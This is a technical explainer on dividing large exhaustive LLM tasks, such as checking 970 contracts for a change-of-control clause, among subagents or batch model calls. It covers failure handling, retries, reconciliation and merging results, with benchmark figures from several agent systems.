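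*Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) compared these two uses on 64 long tasks from the SkillsBench benchmark, testing two sets of folders with several models. People wrote the first set, which mostly contained relevant knowledge but rarely specified what a subagent would receive or should return. With these folders, a single agent using skills did as well as or better than subagents for every model.

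The researchers created the second set from successful runs. Each folder contained a procedure and an input-output contract specifying the information the subagent needs and the result it must return. With these folders, subagents did better, especially with smaller models. Their advantage also held up better when the researchers filled the main agent's context with descriptions of tools the task didn't require.

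Subagents used substantially more tokens in total, but for the stronger models, the fullest window held less text on more than 80% of the tasks. This supports the researchers' explanation that subagents help by keeping each window short. Some weaker models showed little or no reduction. The researchers think these models, when working with skills in a single window, often abandoned the task before the window filled.

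The experiment has two limits. The second set of folders came from successful runs on the same tasks, and the comparison left out the 23 benchmark tasks for which the researchers couldn't make such folders. Subagents may therefore do less well on new tasks without a proven procedure. The benchmark also measures whether an agent completes a task, so the results don't show whether subagents cover more of a large collection.

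For the contracts job, an input-output contract is easy to write:

| | What the prompt specifies |
|---|---|
| Input | The contract number, the agreement and all its amendments, and the definition of a change-of-control clause |
| Procedure | Read every file to the end, and apply the amendments in order of date |
| Output | The contract number, a status, the exact wording of any clause, and the names of the files read |

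"Look through these contracts and tell me about any ownership issues" would be a poor prompt for a subagent. One might list every mention of shares, another might report only serious risks, and the orchestrator would have no consistent way to combine their answers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments with groups of agents. The agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but run into trouble as equals with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

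### Which jobs suit subagents

Anthropic's advice to remove subagents is mainly about systems that divide work by role. A company might have one agent that sorts incoming questions, another that plans the answer, and a separate specialist for each product. Often each team has built its own subagent, so the system mirrors the company's organisation chart. One company had a dozen specialist subagents behind a single customer service agent, which made replies slower and their tone inconsistent.

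In comparisons at several companies, Anthropic found that a single agent with skills frequently gave better results than subagents, often at lower cost and with less delay. The opening summary in Anthropic's article gives no figures, and the examples are customer-facing agents that handle one request at a time. For example, a customer who asks about a late delivery and then wants a refund is better off with one agent that remembers the whole conversation.

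The contracts job divides work by item instead. Each subagent does the same task on a different contract, and no answer depends on the others. Anthropic's article recommends reserving subagents for this kind of work, where many tasks can run in parallel and each needs a fresh context that the harness can discard afterward. It also recommends them when a long context measurably lowers an agent's performance, or when an agent has trouble choosing among its tools or has conflicting instructions.

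An extreme case is the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote the first complete version, which Anthropic published in September 2026, and that a team of 1,000 agents later reproduced it using a shared database. A formal proof consists of many smaller statements, and a computer can check the proof of each one and reject it if an agent got it wrong. Contract reviews are just as easy to divide, but they have no such check, so a subagent's wrong answer can go straight into the final list.

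For common jobs, the choice might look like this:

| Job | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Check one or two contracts | One agent | There is too little work to divide |
| Check 1,000 contracts for one clause | A separate subagent or model call for each contract or small batch | The answers don't depend on one another |
| Compare 12 contracts with the same supplier | One agent | The terms may refer to or contradict one another |
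| Answer customers' questions | One agent with skills | Each question may depend on earlier ones |
| Find bugs in a large program | Subagents for each part, then one agent for the connections between parts | Some bugs involve several files |

The first two rows agree with an example in Anthropic's documentation, described by Digital Matters, in which a contract-reviewing agent is told to start a workflow for more than a few contracts but to handle one or two itself. Anthropic also recommends workflows for searching an entire codebase for bugs or changing 500 files.

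The number of contracts at which subagents become worthwhile depends on the agent. OverclaimBench suggests that this number can be well below what fits in the context window, since agents skipped files even in collections that filled only a small part of it. A company can test this on about 50 contracts that a lawyer has already reviewed. One agent reads all 50, and then subagents read five each with the same instructions. The company can compare how many contracts the agents read to the end, how many known clauses they found, and what each method cost. If the single agent does as well as the subagents, it is the simpler choice for jobs of that size.

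Many of the 1,000 contracts may not need a subagent. If a script can put the agreement, its amendments and the question into one prompt, a single model call can answer the question without tools. This leaves out the harness's instructions, and the model can't miss a file by not opening it. A subagent is worth using when it has to find something first, such as an amendment stored in another folder or the standard terms that a contract refers to.

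## Handing out the items and getting every result back

Whether the company uses subagents or single model calls, something has to send out all 970 contracts, identify which answers are missing, and resend those contracts. The model can do this itself, one turn at a time, write a script to do it, or call an existing batch tool. The methods differ in what happens to a contract when its worker (the subagent or model call that handles it) fails.

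### Who runs the loop

Having the model run the loop is manageable with 10 contracts but risky with 970. The model decides at every turn which subagents to start next, and every answer goes into its context window. At 200 tokens per answer, 970 answers take up 194,000 tokens, and writing 970 prompts of 150 tokens each adds 145,500. After a few hundred contracts, the model has to work out which ones it has already sent from a long conversation or a summary of one.

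In Claude Code's dynamic workflows, the model writes a JavaScript program that holds the loop and the intermediate results. According to Anthropic, only the final answer returns to the model's context. The program calls `agent()` to start one subagent, `pipeline()` to run one for each item on a list, or `parallel()` to run several at the same time and wait for them all to finish.

A program won't miscount at contract 600, but the model can make mistakes when writing it. The program might process only the first 200 files, or skip the last group because it is smaller than the others. Claude Code can show the script before running it, so a user can check that it reads the whole item list. Claude Code also advises the model on how many agents to use, but an explicit request overrides this advice, so a user who wants one agent per contract can ask for that. Anthropic recommends trying a workflow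 on a small part of the job first. Once a script works, the user can save it and give it a new list each time.

A fixed batch tool gives the model fewer chances to make mistakes. In February 2026, OpenAI added an experimental batch tool called `spawn_agents_on_csv` to Codex. *Agent jobs (spawn_agents_on_csv) + progress UI (#10935)* describes it as a tool for map-reduce work on code repositories of any size, and OpenAI's *Subagents* explains how to use it. The agent writes a CSV file (a table in plain text) with one row per item, then calls the tool once with an instruction such as "Review {path}". The tool fills in the path from each row, starts one subagent per row, waits for the whole batch to finish, and writes the results to another CSV file.

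In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) describe two similar tools in their coding agent, Volt. LCM, or Lossless Context Management, is a system that stores an agent's full history outside its context window. The `llm_map` tool makes one model call per item, without tools, and runs 16 calls at a time by default. The `agentic_map` tool gives each item its own subagent, which can open files and run code. For the contracts, `llm_map` would be enough if a script had already combined each agreement and its amendments into one text, while `agentic_map` would suit contracts whose amendments the worker has to find.

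Both tools read the items from one file and write the answers to another, so neither the items nor the answers pass through the main agent's context. A database records whether each item is pending, running, completed or failed. A worker locks an item before starting on it so no other worker can take it.

Ehrlich and Blackman compare model-written loops to GOTO, a flexible command in early programming languages that let a program jump to any line. It caused many bugs, and later languages mostly replaced it with standard loops. A model that writes its own loop risks bugs too, because it has to get the retries, the parallel work and the record-keeping right every time. They concede that this argument weakens as models write more reliable code. Reusing a saved script also avoids much of the problem, because the model no longer rewrites the loop for every job. A script is also more flexible because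 it can send a doubtful contract to a stronger model straight away, whereas an agent with a batch tool has to wait for the batch to finish and then start another.

Ehrlich and Blackman, whose company Voltropy makes Volt, compared Volt with an early 2026 version of Claude Code on OOLONG, a benchmark that requires combining information from all parts of a long text. One task is to count how many of 3,182 questions are of a certain type. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.6, with Haiku 4.5 available for small tasks. Volt scored 74.8 on average and Claude Code 70.3. Claude Code was slightly ahead on texts of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, but Volt led by 12.6 points at 512,000 tokens and by 4.3 at a million.

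In Claude Code, the model had to work out how to divide the text, typically by reading files in order or writing short scripts, while in Volt it could hand the items to `llm_map`. Volt's lead is some evidence that the fixed tool helps, but Volt also manages its conversation history differently, which could explain part of the difference. The size of the lead also depends on which tasks are counted. The researchers excluded tasks where Opus 4.6 recognised the public dataset and answered from memory. With all tasks included, the scores were 74.3 and 72.0.

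### One row for each item

A-MapReduce is a research system that applies the same idea to web searches whose answer is a large table. *A-MapReduce* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of listing the ten richest people according to *Forbes* for each year from 2019 to 2024, a table of 60 rows. A manager agent first searches for the items that belong in the table. It then prepares a task matrix, a template and a batching strategy, and passes them to a tool that runs the search agents.

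| Part | What it contains | For the contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Task matrix | One row per item, with the facts already known | 970 rows, each with a contract number and its file names |
| Template | A question with blanks for the facts in a row | "Find any change-of-control clause in contract __, files __" |
| Batching strategy | How to divide the rows among agents | One contract per agent, or all contracts with one supplier |

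The manager can give every row its own agent, group rows that share a value, or choose the groups itself. If it leaves some rows out of the groups it chooses, the tool splits the leftover rows into fixed-size batches so they still reach an agent.

In the *Forbes* example, assigning one agent per row took 60 agents, 39 minutes and $1.56. Grouping the rows by year took 6 agents, 32 minutes and $1.20, and the item F1 score, which measures how many individual values were right, rose from 0.76 to 0.79. Grouping helps here because the ten rows for a year can share sources. A more conventional multi-agent system worked through the years in sequence, gradually overwrote its earlier findings, and failed to produce a valid table.

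The manager's instructions require it to state the number of rows and forbid it to start the search agents until the list of items is complete. The code also raises an error if the matrix leaves out an item the system listed earlier. This helps prevent items from being lost between the list and the agents.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on WideSearch, a benchmark of such table-building tasks. All the systems below used GPT-5-mini. Row F1 is stricter than item F1 because a row counts only if every item in it is correct.

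| System | Item F1 | Row F1 | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smolagents | 51.3% | 23.0% | 44 |
| Flash-Searcher | 55.0% | 34.4% | 20 |
| A-MapReduce without memory | 64.6% | 41.6% | 24 |
| A-MapReduce | 67.8% | 45.2% | 16 |

The full system keeps a memory of earlier tasks and how well each strategy worked, so the version without memory is a better test of the matrix and the batches. That version was more accurate than Flash-Searcher but slower. Even the full system got the whole table right in only 7.5% of attempts, compared with 6.4% for Flash-Searcher.

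In a separate comparison, the researchers removed parts of A-MapReduce. Without the matrix and the template, row F1 fell from 43.7% to 37.9% and the cost per task rose from $0.60 to $1.08. Item F1 fell by only 2.2 points, so the system still found most of the individual values but completed fewer rows. Removing the batching strategy lowered row F1 to 37.3%. GPT-5-mini is a small, older model, and a stronger one might depend less on these structures.

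### What a failed worker leaves behind

| Method | Automatic retries | What remains of a failed item |
|---|---|---|
| Model starts subagents turn by turn | None, unless the model decides to retry | An error in the model's context |
| Claude Code workflow | Up to five restarts if an agent stalls | An empty entry, or an error that ends the run |
| Codex CSV tool | None documented | A row marked with an error |
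| `llm_map` and `agentic_map` | Up to a limit that the developer can set | The status "failed" in the database |
| A-MapReduce | Two by default, then a repair round for gaps | A row of empty text |

When a subagent in Claude Code stalls on all six attempts, the result depends on how the script started it. If the script started it directly and waited for the answer, the run ends with an error, which is hard to miss. If the script started it inside `parallel()` or `pipeline()`, the run continues with null, an empty value, in place of the answer. Stopping a single subagent by hand also produces a null.

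The example in Anthropic's October 2026 documentation still ends with `.filter(Boolean)`, which deletes the nulls. This shortens the list and can also match answers to the wrong contracts. If the third of 970 results is null and the script matches answers to contracts by position after the deletion, the third contract gets the fourth's answer, the fourth gets the fifth's, and so on. The script should therefore attach a contract number to every answer and list the contracts with a null before deleting anything.

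A usage limit can cause many failures at once. Recent versions of Claude Code can pause a workflow when a subscriber reaches the limit and resume it after the limit resets. In older versions, the affected agents fail, so a job that reaches the limit at contract 600 could return nulls for most of the remaining contracts.

Claude Code can also require answers in a fixed format, called a schema, and gives the subagent five attempts to produce a valid answer before the call fails. A badly designed schema makes failures more likely. For example, if the schema requires a quotation of a particular clause from every contract, the subagent can't answer honestly for a contract without that clause.

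The Codex tool is safer in one respect, because a failed item keeps its row. Each worker must report its result exactly once. If it exits without reporting, Codex marks the row with an error, and the exported file has columns for the status and the last error. These columns help only if the next step reads them. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Multi-Agent Patterns in Production* describes an audit of old code where a second command selects only the rows marked as high risk and needing a fix. A failed row has neither mark, so the command skips that file as if it were safe.

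Vaughan recommends comparing the number of rows in the output and input files, but that would miss these failures because Codex writes a row for a failed worker too. If all 970 workers failed, both files would still have 970 rows. The check has to count the rows with a successful status and a valid answer.

A worker that reports correctly may still appear to have failed if the tool saves its answer and updates its status in separate steps. Another part of the program can check the item between those steps, when it still seems unfinished. In March 2026 OpenAI fixed a timing bug at the end of these Codex jobs by combining the two steps into one (OpenAI, *Commit graph*, 2026).

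Developers may need to check whether their version of Codex still has the CSV tool. OpenAI's documentation covered it in June 2026, but OpenAI had removed that section by September. The tool also required the `features.enable_fanout` setting to be on, according to HexDocs' *Subagents*, documentation for a third-party Codex library.

In Volt, the tools check each answer against the required format. If an answer doesn't fit, the worker gets a message explaining the error and tries again, up to the retry limit. After that, the database marks the item as permanently failed. Ehrlich and Blackman leave combining the answers to ordinary code, which can rely on every valid answer having the same structure.

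A-MapReduce hides failures more than the other tools do. When a batch runs out of retries, the tool fills that batch's rows with empty text so that the output is always a well-formed table. The manager may then send one more request for the missing rows and values, but after that it finishes and leaves any remaining blanks. A blank could mean that the agent searched and found nothing, or that it crashed before it could search.

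### Losses that don't look like failures

A worker can also hang without crashing. By default, Codex's CSV tool gives each worker 30 minutes, and Codex runs at most six agents at once. If 29 of the 970 workers hang, they take up 14.5 hours of worker time, which delays the job by almost two and a half hours. A shorter limit would avoid the delay, but it might cut off workers with unusually long contracts, so the results would keep missing contracts of that kind. It is better to time a few of the longest contracts first and set the limit well above those times.

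Claude Code limits how long an agent can go without producing output, not how long it can run in total. It restarts an agent that exceeds this limit, but doesn't count time the agent spends waiting for its own tools. An agent that is still working through a long contract can therefore continue.

Timeouts inside a tool are harder to notice. Vaughan warns about an agent that fetched server logs through a tool with a 30-second limit. When the logs were large, the agent returned an empty summary and no error. A document archive could fail the same way on a long contract, and the worker would correctly report that the empty text it received contained no clause. The script can catch this by comparing the amount of text each worker received with the size of the file.

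Missing permissions can affect a whole group of contracts. An action that needs new approval fails when nobody is available to give it, such as during an unattended Codex run. If the old scans are in a restricted folder, every worker assigned to one of them could fail. Anthropic advises users to approve the necessary tools before starting a long workflow.

An orchestrator that starts subagents turn by turn may also write its report too early, for example when 900 of the 970 answers have arrived, especially if those 900 seem to give a clear result. A code example in OpenAI's *multi agent* instructs the orchestrator to wait for two subagents, which each summarise one software release, before combining their findings. OpenAI also advises users to state in the prompt whether Codex should wait for every subagent. Such instructions are less reliable than `parallel()` or the CSV tool, where the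 program does the waiting and the model can't skip it.

Mistakes in dividing up the work don't produce an error either. Suppose the orchestrator describes the batches in its own words and gives contracts C-0401 to C-0450 to two workers, but C-0451 to C-0500 to nobody. Every worker succeeds and the total is still 970, so you can find the mistake only by comparing contract numbers. Volt's locks prevent two workers from taking the same item. Without such a tool, a script should split the item list into batches and put the exact contract numbers in each prompt. A range such as "C-0401 to C-0450" is riskier because it may include excluded contracts.

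When workers can start other workers, a contract may pass from one to the next without any of them reading it. By default, the June version of Codex didn't let subagents start further subagents, which prevented this. Volt lets them, but a subagent that hands work to another has to state which part it is passing on and which part it will still do itself. If it keeps nothing, the system refuses the request. Ehrlich and Blackman argue that this guarantees an end to the chain, since each agent passes on less than it received. But an agent could keep a trivial task, such as checking the answer, and pass on all the reading, which weakens the guarantee. Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway chains in their tests.

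### One record for every contract

One remedy for all these problems is to keep exactly one result record for every contract on the list and have a script fill in everything that doesn't require judgement.

| Field | Example | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | C-0412 | Script |
| Status | No clause | Worker, or the script if the worker fails |
| Quotation | None | Worker |
| Text received | 41,200 of 41,200 characters | Script, from the tool log |
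| Attempts | 1 | Script |
| Last error | None | Script |
| Instructions | Version 3 | Script |

If each call contains one contract, the script should fill in the contract number because it knows which contract it sent. With several contracts in one call, the model has to write the numbers itself, and the script should reject the answer unless it contains exactly the numbers in that batch.

If someone changes the instructions during the job, it matters which version each agent used. Vaughan describes a similar risk in software projects, where agents that read a shared specification at different times may follow different versions of it. Vaughan suggests giving every agent a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes whenever the text does. For the contracts, recording a version number with each answer lets the company find every answer that used an outdated definition of the clause.

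The status needs enough values to separate an answer from the lack of one:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pending | No worker has answered yet |
| Clause found | The worker read the contract and quoted a clause |
| No clause | The worker read the whole contract and found none |
| Could not read | The worker reported a problem, such as a password |
| Failed | The worker crashed, timed out or gave an invalid answer |

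Claude Code's built-in research workflow makes a similar distinction. It has agents check the claims in a report and removes those that don't hold up. If an error prevents the agents from checking a claim, the report lists it as unverified rather than refuted.

The whole procedure fits in a short program:

```
for each contract on the item list:
    create a record with status "pending" and 0 attempts

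repeat up to 3 times:
    for each contract with status "pending" or "failed":
        add 1 to its attempts
        answer = run_worker(instructions, contract)
        if the answer is valid and belongs to this contract:
            save the answer and its status
        else:
            set the status to "failed" and save the error
    wait before the next round

missing    = numbers on the list without a record
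unexpected = numbers in the records but not on the list
repeated   = numbers with more than one record
unresolved = contracts with status "pending", "failed"
             or "could not read"

stop with an error if missing, unexpected or repeated is not empty
put every unresolved contract in the report
```

The program creates all 970 records before it starts any workers. If a worker disappears, its record stays in the file as "pending" or "failed". The three comparisons after the loop are the reconciliation. They should find no mismatches if this program did all the work, but they are essential when the answers come from another tool, such as an exported CSV file. In that case, the program can create a new "pending" record for each missing number and rerun the loop for those contracts only.

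A contract can also get two answers if a slow worker finishes after the program has replaced it. The program should keep the first valid answer and never let a later error overwrite it. If both answers are valid but disagree, the program can save the second one separately and mark the contract for review. Saving each record to disk as it arrives also lets the program resume after an interruption.

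### What retries can and can't fix

The best-known model for this kind of program is MapReduce, which Jeffrey Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat of Google described in 2004. It divided large computations among hundreds or thousands of ordinary computers, some of which were bound to fail during a long job. A central program, the master, regularly contacted every worker. If a worker stopped responding, the master gave its tasks to other workers, including the map tasks it had finished, because their results were on the failed machine's disk.

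Running a task again didn't help when a particular record crashed the program every time, so MapReduce had an optional feature for skipping bad records. Before processing a record, the worker stored the record's number. If the program crashed, the worker sent that number to the master in a last message. After more than one crash on the same record, the master instructed the next worker to skip it.

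Dean and Ghemawat thought this was acceptable for some jobs, such as computing statistics on a large dataset, where a few missing records hardly change the result. It isn't acceptable when the purpose is to find every contract with a particular clause. The program can still give up on a contract after several attempts, but it has to report which one.

A job needs both retries and a list of permanent failures. If each of the 970 contracts has a 3% chance of failing, about 29 fail in the first round. If the failures are random and independent, the chance that a contract fails three times in a row is 0.03³, so two retries leave an average of 970 × 0.03³, or about 0.03 contracts. At that rate, the company would lose about one contract in nearly 40 runs of the job.

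The first round would look the same if ten of the contracts were too long for the model's context window and failed every time, while each of the other 960 had a 2% chance of failing.

| Contracts still without an answer | All failures random | Ten files too long |
|---|---|---|
| After the first round | 29 | 29 |
| After one retry | 0.9 | 10.4 |
| After two retries | 0.03 | 10.0 |

The first retry distinguishes the two cases. If almost every contract then succeeds, the failures were probably random. If about ten still fail, repeating the same attempt wastes money, and the program should handle those contracts differently, for example by splitting each long contract into overlapping parts or using a model with a larger context window. If the error message already gives the reason for a failure, the program can skip the retries for that contract.

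Random failures aren't always independent, either. If the model provider has a ten-minute outage, three attempts within one minute will all fail, so the program should wait longer before each round, perhaps one minute and then half an hour. Running too many workers at once can also cause failures. Vaughan reports that Codex jobs with more than 16 simultaneous agents sometimes failed to write to their shared database, and recommends no more than 12. If many workers fail at once, reducing their number may help more than repeating the calls.

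One bad contract can make its whole batch fail. If the ten long contracts are in ten different batches of ten, all ten batches may fail every time, and the company would lose the results for 100 contracts, 90 of which have nothing wrong with them. After a batch has failed twice, the program should send its contracts separately. This takes 100 extra calls, but it gets results for the 90 and identifies the ten that need other treatment.

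Retrying a failed worker is safe if its job only involves reading. If the job changes something, the failed worker may already have done part of it. When Claude Code restarts a stalled agent, the new attempt has no record of what the old one did, but the old one's file changes remain. A retried worker that emails suppliers could send the same message twice, so it should first check whether an earlier attempt already sent it.

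Unlike most MapReduce programs, which give the same output whenever they process the same record, a model may find a clause in one run and miss it in the next. The program should therefore retry only the contracts that have no valid answer. A second reading of contracts marked "no clause" can help find missed clauses, but it is a separate check, and the program should keep both answers.

In the illustrative job, retries add only about one clause to the final list. In the original calculation, answers came back for 941 of the 970 contracts, and the list had about 38.5 of the 50 clauses. If retries fix all 29 missing contracts and the later losses stay the same, the list has about 39.7. If the ten long contracts still fail, it has about 39.3. But retrying takes only about 40 extra calls in the example with ten long files, and the company also learns exactly which contracts have no answer.

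Those contracts belong in the final report, with a reason and a next step:

| Contract | Attempts | Reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-0218 | 3 | Too long for the context window | Split into parts and read again |
| C-0655 | 1 | File is damaged | Ask the supplier for a copy |
| C-0733 | 1 | Password-protected | Ask the purchasing department for the password |

The summary should also give the counts, for example "960 of 970 contracts processed, 10 not read". If the report names only the contracts that contain a given clause, a reader will assume that the unread ones don't have it.

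## Combining results without losing findings

When the workers have finished, the company has 970 result records, about 40 of which report a change-of-control clause. The reduce step turns all the records into one list or report. Code can join them, one model can read them all and write a summary, or several models can summarise groups of records before another model combines the summaries into one. Code keeps every record that its instructions don't exclude, but a model writing a summary has to leave things out and may omit a contract.

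### Joining the records with code

A short script can select the records with the status "clause found", count them, sort them by supplier and write them to a table. If 40 records have that status, the table has 40 rows. The original calculation for this job was based on losing 5% of the recognised clauses during merging, but this script would lose none.

*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) tests a system built this way. A parent agent writes a script that starts many subagents, each subagent saves its answer as a structured record, and the script combines the records. On 199 questions from OOLONG, the benchmark that Ehrlich and Blackman used for Volt, the system scored 81.4% with GPT-5, compared with 71.8% for Codex with the same model and 59.2% for GPT-5 reading the whole text at once. Some of the gain over Codex probably came from reading the items more accurately, because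 Codex sorted them with search patterns while the new system used a model.

Code can't correct a subagent's wrong answer, though. The system scored only 69% on questions that asked for a number, partly because OOLONG gives 75% credit for a count that is off by one and 56% for a count that is off by two. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, and gets 99% right. On average, it misses five positive reviews and counts five negative ones as positive. The total may still be exactly 500, so a correct total doesn't show that the list of positive reviews is correct.

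### Asking one model to combine everything

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of questions about large collections of short texts, such as which label is most common or how many texts have a certain label. Each text is easy to label on its own. To find out what made the questions hard, the researchers put the correct label next to every text, so the models only had to pick out the relevant texts and count them. The scores of four models rose by just 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty was in combining the information.

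With 128,000 tokens of text, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 62%. Some models often failed to answer. With twice as much text, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45% because it reached its output limit while still reasoning.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LongHarness Bench*, ran a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 50 OOLONG questions with 128,000 tokens of text each.

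| How the model worked | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole text directly | 64% | $0.69 |
| ReAct, with search tools | 70% | $0.75 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent | 74% | $2.08 |
| RLM, which sends pieces to further model calls | 78% | $3.70 |
| mini-swe-agent, which works with files and scripts | 86% | $0.22 |

With 50 questions, a gap of a few points means little, but every harness did better than direct reading, and the most accurate one was also the cheapest.

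A script can select the 40 contract records that report a clause, which cuts the text the model has to read from 194,000 tokens for all 970 records to 8,000. A model can then read all 40 in one call and describe what they have in common. A one-page summary is still too short to describe each contract. It holds about 700 tokens, or 17 per contract, which is hardly enough for the contract's number and the supplier's name. The company should therefore get the full table along with the summary.

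### Summaries of summaries

If the findings are too long for one call, a model can summarise them in groups. With groups of ten, 970 records become 97 summaries, then ten, then one, in three levels. If each level keeps 95% of the findings, 86% (0.95³) remain after all three, or about 34 of 40. The 95% is only an illustration, and the table shows how many of the 40 would remain at other rates.

| Levels | Each level keeps 99% | Each level keeps 95% | Each level keeps 90% |
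|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.6 | 38.0 | 36.0 |
| 2 | 39.2 | 36.1 | 32.4 |
| 3 | 38.8 | 34.3 | 29.2 |

Larger groups need fewer levels, but the model then has to compress each group more, so it may keep less at each level.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured the loss from repeated summarising in 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one version, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played one round each, and each used the previous note and its own round to write a note of at most 300 characters for the next agent. That was enough space to state the rules, since the games' designer had done so for every game, and a model given the designer's notes won almost every time.

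All six models learned less in the chain, losing 19% to 48% of what the single agent gained from its history. Liu then let each writer read the full record of all earlier rounds while keeping the 300-character limit. In the games with the largest losses, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes contained 47% of the facts about the rules, up from 24%. Telling the writers to record evidence or keep a structured ledger made little difference.

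These percentages don't carry over to contracts, because the agents had to work out the rules over several rounds, while a clause is usually visible in one document. But they are a good reason to write higher-level summaries from the original records rather than earlier summaries, whenever the records fit.

Summarising in levels can still be better than having a model read a very long text at once. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) measured fact recall, the share of expected facts that a summary contained. On lawsuits, merging summaries scored 41.5% and writing a summary in one step scored 37.3%. On books, the figures were 32.7% and 25.8%. Both methods missed more than half of the facts, which is acceptable for a plot summary but not for a list of contracts.

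On the lawsuits, fact recall rose to 44.1% when the model merging the summaries also received relevant source passages, and fell to 35.6% when those passages replaced the summaries. *SPD-RAG* (2026), a system with one subagent per document, replaces the summaries with source passages when it merges, so it may be losing some facts for no benefit.

### What to do with uncertain answers

Even if the merge loses no records, the orchestrator can choose the wrong ones to keep. This happened in two of Claude Opus 5.5's runs on MExAS, the exhaustive-search benchmark.

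In the search for contradictions, Opus had its subagents add a question mark to any label they were unsure of. Opus then used code to confirm that every record had exactly one label. The subagents had labeled 11,727 records as contradictions and marked another 5,161 as uncertain. Opus looked at 30 of the uncertain ones, judged about 23 to be real, and added all 5,161 to its answer. According to the dataset's labels, only 26.4% of them were real.

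| Answers included | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Certain contradictions only | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Certain and uncertain ones | 79.7% | 54.9% |

The small sample doesn't explain the mistake, because if 23 of 30 random records are real, the 95% interval for the whole group is about 59% to 88%, well above 26.4%. Errors in the dataset explain some of the gap. GPT-6.2 Sol reviewed 33 of Opus's supposed false alarms on this task and attributed 12 to errors in the dataset's labels. If the same share of the supposed false alarms in the uncertain group were mislabeled, about 53% of the group would be real. That is still below Opus's estimate of 77%, so Opus was probably too lenient when it checked its subagents' work.

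Adding the uncertain records was defensible for someone who must not miss anything, since it brought in about 1,360 more answers along with about 3,800 false alarms. The benchmark required a single list, but a company could get the uncertain records as a second list and decide how much of it to go through. Opus could also have read all 5,161 uncertain records. At the collection's average length, they come to about 275,000 tokens, which would have fit in its context window.

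In the other run, the search for medical articles about five drug reactions, Opus lost 196 answers because its subagents had rated them below a cutoff. Zhang and colleagues published the code that chose the cutoffs. It treated each rating as a probability and looked for the cutoff with the highest expected F1:

expected F1 = 2 × (sum of the ratings kept) / (number of articles kept + sum of all ratings)

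Suppose a subagent rates ten contracts at 0.9 and twenty at 0.3. If the ratings are accurate, the first group contains nine clauses and the second contains six. Keeping only the first group gives an F1 score of 2 × 9 / (10 + 15), or 0.72. Keeping both gives 2 × 15 / (30 + 15), or 0.67. The code would therefore discard the second group, which probably contains six clauses. That may be reasonable when false alarms matter as much as missed answers, but it is wrong for a search meant to find everything.

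The ratings were also unreliable because many subagents saw only excerpts. Opus set the cutoff at 0.4 for three of the five reactions. One article, whose excerpt left out a possible drug reaction, got 0.15. An orchestrator could have a second worker read articles with middling or low ratings in full instead of discarding them, and use the ratings to decide which to read first.

### When two workers agree

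Another way to combine results is to have two workers check every item and compare their answers. Opus tried this on 2,338 clinical notes, 90 of which contained a medical error. The first pass flagged 241 notes and the second flagged 195, with 174 in both. Opus cleared 19 of the 174 and added 17 others after more checks, leaving 172 notes on its final list. The list included 87 of the 90 notes with errors and 85 false alarms, 71 of which both passes had flagged.

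Agreement was weak evidence here because both passes used the same model. The subagents in the first pass were also told that perhaps half of the notes contained an error, when only 3.8% did. Those in the second pass were told that the share was unknown, but the two passes still agreed on many false alarms.

Requiring passes to agree can also lose findings. If two independent passes each find 90% of the clauses, 81% of the clauses will appear in both sets of results and 99% in at least one. It is safer to accept a clause from either pass and then have a model or a person check its quotation against the contract.

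### Duplicates and shortened answers

Removing duplicates is risky because different contracts can contain the same clause. Suppose six of the 40 contracts use the same template. A script that removes records with identical quotations would keep only one of the six, shrinking the list to 35. An orchestrator that removes records with similar meanings could lose even more.

Identical text is common in real contract data. When Zhang and colleagues adapted CUAD, a collection of contract clauses, for their benchmark, they merged 2,057 of its 13,101 entries into others with the same text. Some of these duplicates probably arose because lawyers had filed one clause under two categories. The researchers kept every category label on the merged entry, and a company that merges clauses should likewise keep every contract number.

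For the contracts, a script should treat two records as duplicates only if they have the same contract number and their quotations come from the same place in the text. To save space, the report can describe the template clause once and list all six contracts underneath.

Workers can also lose findings by shortening their answers. If the prompt asks for "key findings", a worker whose batch contains eight clauses may return five. Partial rankings are harder to notice, as in this example where each worker reports only the two suppliers with the most clauses in its batch:

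| Batch | Clauses per supplier | What the worker reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 5, B: 4, C: 3 | A and B |
| 2 | D: 5, E: 4, C: 3 | D and E |
| 3 | F: 5, G: 4, C: 3 | F and G |

Supplier C has nine clauses, more than any other, but none of the workers mentions it. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports a related failure in a model trained to divide long documents among agents. To find a document's most common words, the model combined results in a way that lost information, and it did worse as the documents grew and filler made the common words harder to spot. Each worker should return all its counts and leave the ranking to the script.

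A worker with many findings can write them to a file and return only the file name and the number of findings. The script can then check that the file contains that many records. Writing to a file also avoids the limits some harnesses put on the length of a tool's output.

### Evidence split between contracts

Even when no worker makes a mistake, the answer may depend on two documents that no single worker read together. For example, contract C-0118 may allow termination after a "Control Event", a term that only the framework agreement, C-0117, defines.

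Random batches rarely bring such a pair together. If a script divides 970 contracts into batches of ten, the chance that two particular contracts land in the same batch is 9 in 969, or 0.9%. Covering every pair with overlapping batches is impractical. There are about 470,000 pairs and each batch covers 45, so the script would need more than 10,000 batches, and a model would read every contract over 100 times. Grouping contracts by supplier or by the documents they refer to takes much less reading.

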